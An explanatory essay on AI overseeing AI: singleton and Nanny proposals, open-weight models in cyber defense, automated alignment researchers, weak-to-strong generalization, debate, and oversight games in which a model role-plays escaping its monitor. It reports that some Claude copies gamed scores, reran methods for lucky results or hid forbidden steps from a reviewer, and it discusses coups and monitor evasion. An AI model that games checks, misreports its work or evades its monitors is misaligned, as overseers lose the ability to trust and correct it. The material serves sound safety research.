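The most general proposal is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with one top decision-maker, which could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could qualify. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions. The attraction is better coordination, since a singleton could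 forbid an arms race that rival powers would all rather avoid but may be unable to stop. Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, perhaps after one agency gained a decisive strategic advantage.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), proposes a temporary AI system to oversee humanity. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, have access to worldwide surveillance, and command a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its mission and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. People would use that time to work out what kind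 of superintelligence they wanted. A 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel argues from five premises. He holds that it is impractical to stop technology from advancing, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less skill, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it all. He also holds that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. When critics asked how the Nanny would spot a smarter rival before someone finished building it, he compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

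The room matters to that comparison because a person in it can see every chimp and take things away from them. The same person would do much worse with chimps scattered across a continent. High intelligence is only one item in Goertzel's specification, and most of the Nanny's power over other systems comes from the surveillance and the robots. He accepts that installing the Nanny would require either one party acting without permission or much closer cooperation between the strongest governments.

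The fourth premise also looks doubtful. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. For example, a machine that can reliably predict what most people would oppose already has quite a good model of human values. Goertzel concedes that specifying the goals is hard and has no perfect solution, but argues that the plan only has to be better than the alternatives.

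A more modest proposal is for the owners of the best models to use them to find and fix software flaws, detect attacks and repair damage, so that weaker systems could do little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic already follow part of this plan by giving selected defenders early access to their strongest models for computer security. This would contain the harm, but the weaker systems would keep running without a stronger system controlling them.

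### What skill does not supply

To control a weaker system, a stronger one needs three things besides skill:

- access, meaning a way to reach the computers the weaker system runs on, or the permissions and power supply it depends on;
- sight, meaning information about what it is doing, such as logs;
- authority, meaning the right to stop it, and enough backing that nobody simply starts it again.

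A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can record requests, ban a user or withdraw the model, and it could delegate this work to a stronger AI system. That system would then control the weaker one, but with powers that still belonged to the company.

The same system would have none of these powers over a model on a stranger's computer. It might be able to break in, but that would give it no authority, and it could not reach a machine that was offline or that it did not know about. Having a copy of the weaker system's code would not guarantee that the stronger one could tell what it will do, because no general method can work out everything a program will do.

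### The test case of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the clearest case of systems outside a stronger AI's control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model, and users can often easily reverse any training to refuse harmful requests. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, could decide who used its GLM-5.3 model only until it released the weights. It held them back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

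Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

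The lag appears to be longer in computer security. In July 2026 AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. On short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it only matched one released almost seven months before it, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of this kind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's security index, so it is unclear whether the gap was still closing. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the latest overall lags, from December, as 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

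A lag in months does not show the size of the skill gap, because the frontier moves unevenly. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading US models in a joint British and American test of offensive security skills. But Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, describes a much closer result. The evaluation company Vals found that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins, against about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder of two scenarios, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

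### What a few months can buy

A lead of several months is enough time to fix a lot of software. In early 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Mozilla and found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. After getting early access to a stronger model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

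It is harder to say how much of this improvement the restricted models caused. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large American firms with early access to the same model. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not get access, but only about 40% more when compared with other large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

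Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. A post on jyn.dev, a personal blog, argues for using the best models to fix flaws across the industry before cheap models spread, but describes getting the fixes installed as the hard part. A published fix can even help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published them but before users received the update. Even with a seven-month lead, defenders can fail to get a fix installed in the few days before attackers are able to use it.

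The lead also does not make the weaker models any less dangerous. If a kind of attack requires a fixed level of skill, anyone can attempt it once open models reach that level, even if closed models are far ahead by then. The lead gives defenders time before that happens and better tools afterwards, but nobody can recall open models after their release.

Defenders also need access to the better tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, an AI company, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. An executive at another company, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, says Hugging Face could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. If he is right, restrictions meant to keep the best models from attackers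 also prevented a victim from using them.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, Delangue about large software companies that can update all their users at once, and Papadatos about organisations with old equipment and few technical staff.

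### A thousand attempts

A guard who stops 99% of attempts is likely to fail within a hundred, and a much better guardian only postpones the problem. If a guardian stops each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it stops all n of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.999 and n = 1,000,

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

To have a 99% chance of stopping a thousand attempts by weaker systems, a stronger system could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. If the number of attempts grew tenfold, the stronger system would have to be ten times more reliable to keep the same odds. Attempts are easy to multiply because copies of an open-weight model are cheap to run.

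Attempts by copies of one model may not be independent, since the copies share the same habits and weaknesses. In the extreme case, all thousand attempts use the same method, which has a 0.1% chance of working, so the guardian stops all of them 99.9% of the time and none of them the rest of the time. The average number of successful attempts is still one, as it is when the attempts are independent, but the guardian's failures all happen together, which makes recovery harder.

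Recovery makes a big difference to the result. Suppose that someone notices and reverses a share r of the failures before they do lasting harm. The chance of getting through n independent attempts without lasting harm is then

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p = 0.999 and n = 1,000 again, reversing 90% of failures raises the chance of no lasting failure from 37% to about 90%, and reversing 99% raises it to about 99%. Backups and practised repair procedures can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the guardian, and they may be easier to get. Similarly, banks don't stop all card fraud, but they can cancel the card and refund the customer.

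Some harms have an r close to zero. A hospital can restore its files from a backup but cannot bring back a patient who died while its systems were down, and nobody can reliably delete a stolen model once copies have spread. A failure may also damage whatever would have repaired it. Bostrom describes this problem for a singleton. When one state fails, its people can leave, and other states can intervene or provide a model for reform. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to flee to or get help from.

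### Can strong models correct weaker ones?

A guardian with full access to a system could retrain it as well as block it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher. Claude's task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, one kind at a time. The behaviours included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

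For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, submitted its code to a monitor for approval, and then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the copies could read one another's findings before they tried again. The rules banned training on the benchmark questions, as well as copying good behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

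On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that went from 40% to 70%, when the optimum was 100%, would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method therefore could not win by doing very well on one benchmark without improving the others.

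According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. Chen and colleagues do not treat that as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and Claude's result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Earlier in 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton also reported in *A3* that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

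In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed the direction, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 to train. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, so the result is only weak evidence about supervision across a wide gap.

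Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that someone can already measure, which excludes rare or new failures because they have no benchmark. They checked only a few general abilities, so the methods may have damaged others. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The experiments also provided conditions that skill alone does not. The researchers owned the computers, could inspect the results and had the right to change the models, which had no means of resisting. They corrected only their own copies, so anyone who had already downloaded the same open-weight models still had the deceptive originals.

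### Would the guardian report honestly?

A guardian's overseers would depend on its reports, so it matters whether those reports are true. The copies of Claude in this study were competing for high scores, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers had Opus 4.8 check all 1,601 runs for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but some copies tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from a confirmed case.

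This is encouraging in one respect, since a model reported misconduct by copies of itself. But the 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating. If the monitor caught only half the cheating, the real rate would be nearly 5%. Measuring the monitor's detection rate would require planting known violations and counting how many it reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. The company warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

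A supervising model can miss a fault, or notice it and leave it out of its report. These failures look the same from outside, and better skills only help with the first. Favouritism is another problem. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to rate their own writing above other text of similar quality, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. It therefore seems unwise to let a supervising model be the only judge of its own copies.

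### Who oversees the guardian, and who commands it?

People would still have to oversee the guardian itself, though defenders can reply that checking one system is less work than checking thousands. Experts could concentrate on the guardian and test it for a long time before giving it any real power, which is roughly what Goertzel recommends. The guardian could also be a specialist that is good at watching and stopping other systems but mediocre at everything else.

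That reply is reasonable for a guardian that runs in one company's data centre, where people can replace it if it goes wrong. It is much weaker for a singleton or a Nanny, which would have to be right the first time and could prevent anyone from correcting it. Having several guardians check one another would help somewhat if they did not share the same flaws.

The other main objection is that the people in charge of the stronger system could misuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to a few leaders, perhaps secretly, and those leaders might have exclusive access to the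 most capable models. A perfectly obedient guardian system would make this danger worse, since whoever commanded it could switch off everyone else's AI systems.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful capabilities so that no single group has them alone. Similar measures could apply to a guardian. For example, a court might have to approve its interventions, or several institutions might each hold part of the authority to use it. But each check would slow the guardian, and a fast attack may be over before a court can rule.

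AISI lists as one benefit of open-weight models that a provider cannot change or withdraw them once they are in use. This would make it harder for a government or company that wanted a monopoly on capable AI to take them away from everyone else, but it also puts them outside a guardian system's control.

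## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Anyone who puts a strong AI system in charge of weaker ones still has to judge the strong one, and may be less skilled than it is. Researchers have mostly tried three approaches. The overseer can train the stronger system on imperfect judgments and hope it learns what the overseer meant rather than the overseer's mistakes. The overseer can also judge a debate between two strong systems. Or the overseer can supervise an only slightly stronger system, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on.

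Most of these experiments use a small language model as the overseer. Researchers can then use questions with known answers to measure how much the overseer misses.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied what might happen when raters no longer can, for instance because a model has written a million lines of complicated code.

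The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human rater. They trained this weak teacher on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. A much larger model, the student, then learned only from those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers. EleutherAI, a research group that has also studied the method, writes the resulting score, the "performance gap recovered", as

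PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

This score has the same form as the one Chen and colleagues used for Claude's retraining methods. Here the baseline is the weak teacher's result, and the ceiling is the result of the copy trained on correct answers. A student that gave all the same answers as its teacher, including the mistakes, would score 0.

Almost every student beat its teacher, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost none of it with the weakest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a standard step in training chatbots.

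A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the labels only need to show it which knowledge to use. A small teacher's mistakes were also hard to copy, and larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did. But students with much weaker teachers started to copy mistakes if training went on too long. Burns and colleagues found the best moment to stop by checking against the correct answers, which a real overseer would not have. Stopping at that point raised recovery on the language tasks by 15 percentage points.

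Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels, produced a larger improvement. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In effect, the method favors the student's predictions over the teacher's labels. That makes sense for getting correct answers out of a knowledgeable model, but less sense for supervising a model the overseer has reason to distrust.

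Burns and colleagues describe two ways their task may be easier than the real one. First, their large models had learned from text in which people perform these tasks well, but no such text exists for tasks that people cannot do. Second, future models will know human habits of thought very well, so they might learn to predict what a human rater would say instead of giving the best answer. The experiment could not test this properly because the large models had little reason to know how a small model makes mistakes.

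### Choosing which labels to trust

Later theoretical work defines the conditions for success more precisely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher must do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies simple regression models, in which the student can be strictly larger than the teacher and still fail to beat it. In some cases, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range. In other cases, the student must exceed a certain size, and then more labels help.

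Other researchers have tried to use only the labels that are likely to help. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student predicts whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it learns from its own answer, and otherwise from the teacher's.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for signs of error in the teacher instead. They train a small neural network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations, the probability that a label is correct. The network learns this on a related task with known answers. The student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct.

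In five of eight pairings, students trained on these filtered labels did as well on multiple-choice questions as students trained on correct answers, and in one pairing they did better. In mathematics, one teacher solved about 4% of a set of competition problems. Training a larger model on this teacher's filtered labels raised the larger model's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, while training it on correct answers raised the score to 22.9%. Unfiltered labels from the same teacher raised it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the filter.

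Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a chain on chess puzzles, in which each student taught a larger one. The last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles. The same model solved 44.1% when it learned directly from the weakest teacher, and 40.0% when it learned from the puzzle collection's official answers. The weak model's labels beat the official answers partly because the filter chose easier puzzles, and partly because some of the moves it kept were better than the official ones, as rated by a chess engine. Using the official answers wherever the two disagreed lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the choice of puzzles.

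This is an advance on the 2023 results, which usually fell well short of training on correct answers. But the filter needs some correct answers from a similar task, and it works less well when the form of the questions changes. It also needs access to the teacher's activations. Nothing comparable is available for a human overseer, so people would need another way to tell which of their own judgments are likely to be wrong.

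Besides correcting badly behaved models, Claude has done research on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two researchers spend seven days tuning four known methods on pairs of chatbot answers, and their best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

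According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on judging whether code was correct. The second-best method made the results on code worse. The study used two small open-weight models, and a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 gave an improvement of half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic says that trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had recovered 78% in the original test. If they are right, the method that recovered 97% has not been tested at that scale.

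Some of the Claude copies also found ways to score well without using the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries because a method that ignores the overseer doesn't test whether the overseer can supervise a stronger system.

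### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate gives an overseer some help, whereas a weak teacher has to rely on its own judgment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

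Debate might let a judge settle questions that would otherwise be too hard. In chess, for example, a judge checking alone whether White can force a win from some position would have to consider every reply to every move. In a debate, one side names White's best move, the other names Black's best reply, and they continue until the game ends. If both sides play perfectly, the judge only needs to follow that one line of moves to learn whether White can force a win.

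Irving and colleagues described this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory they require. Without debaters, a judge with limited time can settle only questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that the judge can check. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

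"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a judge program that received only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When two competing agents chose the pixels, it identified 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents could not invent pixels, which made this test easier than a debate in language, where debaters can invent evidence.

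Later experiments used language models as debaters, often on questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate is commonly compared with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three such studies: Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the 2023 study, consultants caused many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancies by obscuring the relevant evidence.

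An earlier study by Parrish and colleagues had not found that debate helped. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues suggested that the results differed because their own judges could not read any of the story, could ask the debaters questions, and could continue a debate until they were ready to decide.

The judges in these story experiments were at a disadvantage mostly because they had not seen the story. They would understand the relevant passage if a debater quoted it. A code reviewer, however, may have the whole program on screen and still not understand it, and quoting parts of it does not help much. According to *The Oversight Game*, Kenton and colleagues found that weaker models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the capability gap was too large.

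Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, the "obfuscated arguments" problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step and show it to the judge. In 2025, researchers proposed a version of debate called prover-estimator debate and worked out conditions under which debates that break a problem into smaller parts can still be trusted. This advances the theory, but someone would still have to show that real arguments meet those conditions.

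### Which judges does debate help?

Two papers from 2026 give a mixed answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate produces better scores for training a stronger model than consultancy or judging the answer alone, and its title indicates that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is less encouraging about AI judges. Its experiment included judges who began with mistaken views and judges who began with well-founded ones, to measure changes of mind in both directions.

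If people do respond to debate differently from weak models, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help human overseers. But the mixed results may be partly because the stronger AI models were only slightly more capable than some of their judges. Some AI judges were also told both to argue from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they may have treated these instructions as conflicting.

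It also matters whether the AI systems argue or cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI consultants try to settle their disagreement step by step. Cooperation did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges can check an agreed solution more easily than they can decide between two sophisticated opponents. These figures come from a single pair of consultants. Cooperation also leaves nobody to object if both consultants make the same mistake or both try to deceive the judge.

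The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relies less on the human judge's impression of an argument. The judge accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim would pass five of them at most about 0.03% of the time, however persuasive the model was. The difficulty is finding checks with such a limit for the question at hand.

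The evidence so far favours debate over listening to a single advocate, but it doesn't show that debate reliably helps judges who are much less capable than the debaters.

### A game between overseer and overseen

Most of these studies compare only a few models, which makes it hard to see how supervision changes as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this by turning oversight into a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and the system it oversees, called Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each game has one winner.

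Engels and colleagues had many models play each other in both roles, and gave each model one Elo rating for its play as Guard and another for its play as Houdini. A model can therefore be good at catching others and poor at escaping notice, or the reverse. They call these domain ratings, and compare them with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

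They expected the relation between general and domain ratings to be a line with a flat stretch at each end. If g is the general rating, the domain rating E is

- E₁, if g is at or below g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E₂, if g is at or above g₂.

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can. Between them, the slope α measures how much general ability helps. If α is 2, a model with 100 more points of general ability is 200 points better at the game.

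Engels and colleagues first tested this curve on Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers gave language models the rules, asked each to write a program to play the game, and had the programs play one another. The results roughly followed the expected curve. The weakest models did uniformly badly, better models improved steadily, and ratings levelled off once models found the winning strategy.

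They then used four games that are closer to oversight. In Debate, the Guard is a judge and the two debaters are Houdinis. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers, the Guards, discuss and vote to identify one secret enemy. In the code-auditing game, Houdini tries to hide a fault in a working program, and the Guard decides whether someone has tampered with it. In Wargames, a role-play about a fictional AI company, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape and the Guard plays its monitor. Another model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded.

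| Game | How ratings changed with general ability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Code auditing | Both improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis changed little | 9.4% |

With a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The success rates are for a Guard that uses the best number of intermediate overseers, so they already include the benefit of nested oversight.

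In debate, a judge 400 points behind is estimated to be right less than two percentage points more often than a coin toss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random players would almost never win the other games. The result does not show that debate is useless, since better judges did improve, although better debaters did not.

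The code-auditing game is the most worrying for the supervision of AI programmers, because general ability helped the system under oversight (Houdini) more than it helped the auditor (Guard). Stronger Houdinis did better because they were more likely to produce an altered program that worked as intended. They were no better at hiding the faults, since Guards caught their working programs about as often as those of weaker models. Their gains should slow once models produce a working program nearly every time, so a linear extrapolation of the results may be too pessimistic about supervising very strong programmers. It could instead be too optimistic, because the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and real software is larger and harder to audit than these single programs.

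### Why intermediate overseers can help

Burns and colleagues tested a simple form of nested oversight in 2023. On chess puzzles, large students did better when two models of intermediate size were placed between them and the weakest teacher. The method helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences. The more recent chain by Uzunoğlu and colleagues is stronger evidence that small steps can work better than one large jump, but it also comes from chess.

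Engels and colleagues worked out when such steps should help in their games. A trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, people treat that Houdini as trustworthy, and it becomes the Guard for the next game. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Two gaps determine the result. The general gap, G, is the difference in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The domain gap, D, is how far the final Houdini's rating in its role exceeds the first Guard's rating in its own. If both slopes are 1, so that each point of general ability adds one point in either role, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

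P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))ⁿ

Suppose G is 500 and D is 300. With one step, the exponent is 300/400, and the Guard wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, the exponent is (300 − 500 + 250)/400, or 0.125, so the Guard wins each game 42.9% of the time and both games 18.4% of the time. A third step makes each game easier for the Guard but lowers its chance of winning all three to 16.4%. The table compares this case with one in which G is 1,000 and D is 0.

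| Steps | G = 500, D = 300: each step | Whole chain | G = 1,000, D = 0: each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 66.2% | 8.4% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

Steps help far more in the second case because the Guard has a much larger lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. In the first case, that lead is 200 points, and the Guard wins about 76% of the time. Each step has to oversee a slightly stronger Houdini, so its success rate stays below 76% however small the step is, and a chain of several steps will probably fail. In the second case, the lead is 1,000 points and the Guard wins about 99.7% of the time, so small steps are almost safe and a chain can contain several of them.

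The case with the larger general gap is easier, but the two cases also differ in their domain gap. Engels and colleagues found that a larger general gap helps the overseer even when the domain gap is fixed. If the final Houdini's general rating is much higher but its domain rating is unchanged, weaker Houdinis must be quite bad at escaping, so the first Guard can oversee them easily.

With slopes of 1, intermediate overseers don't help if D equals G. Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are then evenly matched, so even a tiny step would fail about half the time. Nested oversight therefore needs a task that favours the overseer at equal general ability. Engels and colleagues recommend designing tasks in which Guards start with an advantage and gain more from general ability than Houdinis do.

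### How far to trust these numbers

The success rates at a gap of 400 points are estimates from fitted lines. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success rates fall quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. This claim extrapolates even further from the data, and it cannot apply to Debate, where the success rate settles near 50% according to the paper.

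The models were also only role-playing. Engels and colleagues told them to deceive or escape, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. A model trained to deceive might behave differently, but the researchers could not train the many models whose makers keep the weights private. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect guide to intelligence because they partly measure which answers people like. The Debate results come from just 20 questions in each of four sets, and in one set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

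Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, and the highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all of the study's models. The newer models' ratings as Guards and Houdinis may not follow the same trends, especially if companies have trained them specifically for code or for finding faults.

The nested calculation also assumes that each step is independent of the others. Shared blind spots could make failures happen together, as with repeated attempts by copies of one model, and the chance that every step succeeds would then be higher than the calculated product. But a step might also appear to succeed while leaving the new Guard with a slight flaw that makes the next step more likely to fail. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.

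I think the hardest assumption to accept is that a Houdini becomes trustworthy when the Guard beats it.

Catching a system in one deception does not change what it will do next. Someone would still have to correct the system and confirm that the correction had worked, and the formula leaves out the chance that this goes wrong. A chain would be safer if a Guard could detect its own uncertainty and stop. That requires good calibration, which a weak teacher also needs according to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

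Even the best chain in the table fails about 5% of the time. If a company ran such a chain for each new generation of models, and any failure meant a permanent loss of control, its chance of still having control would drop below half after about 14 generations. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American rules that call for fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and fewer than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

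## How do AI systems compare with the best human programmers in contests?

In the oversight games, an overseer's chances depended heavily on how far it was behind the system it oversaw. Programming contests are the easiest way to compare AI systems with human programmers, because both can attempt the same unseen problems in the same time and a program marks the answers. In 2024, an AI system finished in the middle of the field at a contest for school students. In 2026, another finished ahead of some of the best adult contestants in the world.

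### What the contests measure

A contest problem describes a task in a page or so and sets limits on running time and memory. Contestants submit a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden test cases. The judge returns only limited feedback, for instance that the answer is wrong or the program is too slow (Li, Sun and colleagues, *GrandCode*, 2026).

Most contests use algorithmic problems, which have an exact answer. The hard part is usually finding a method that is fast enough. Suppose the task is to check whether a list of a million numbers contains duplicates. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion steps, but sorting the list first puts equal numbers next to each other and takes only about 20 million. In real contest problems, this kind of shortcut is much harder to find.

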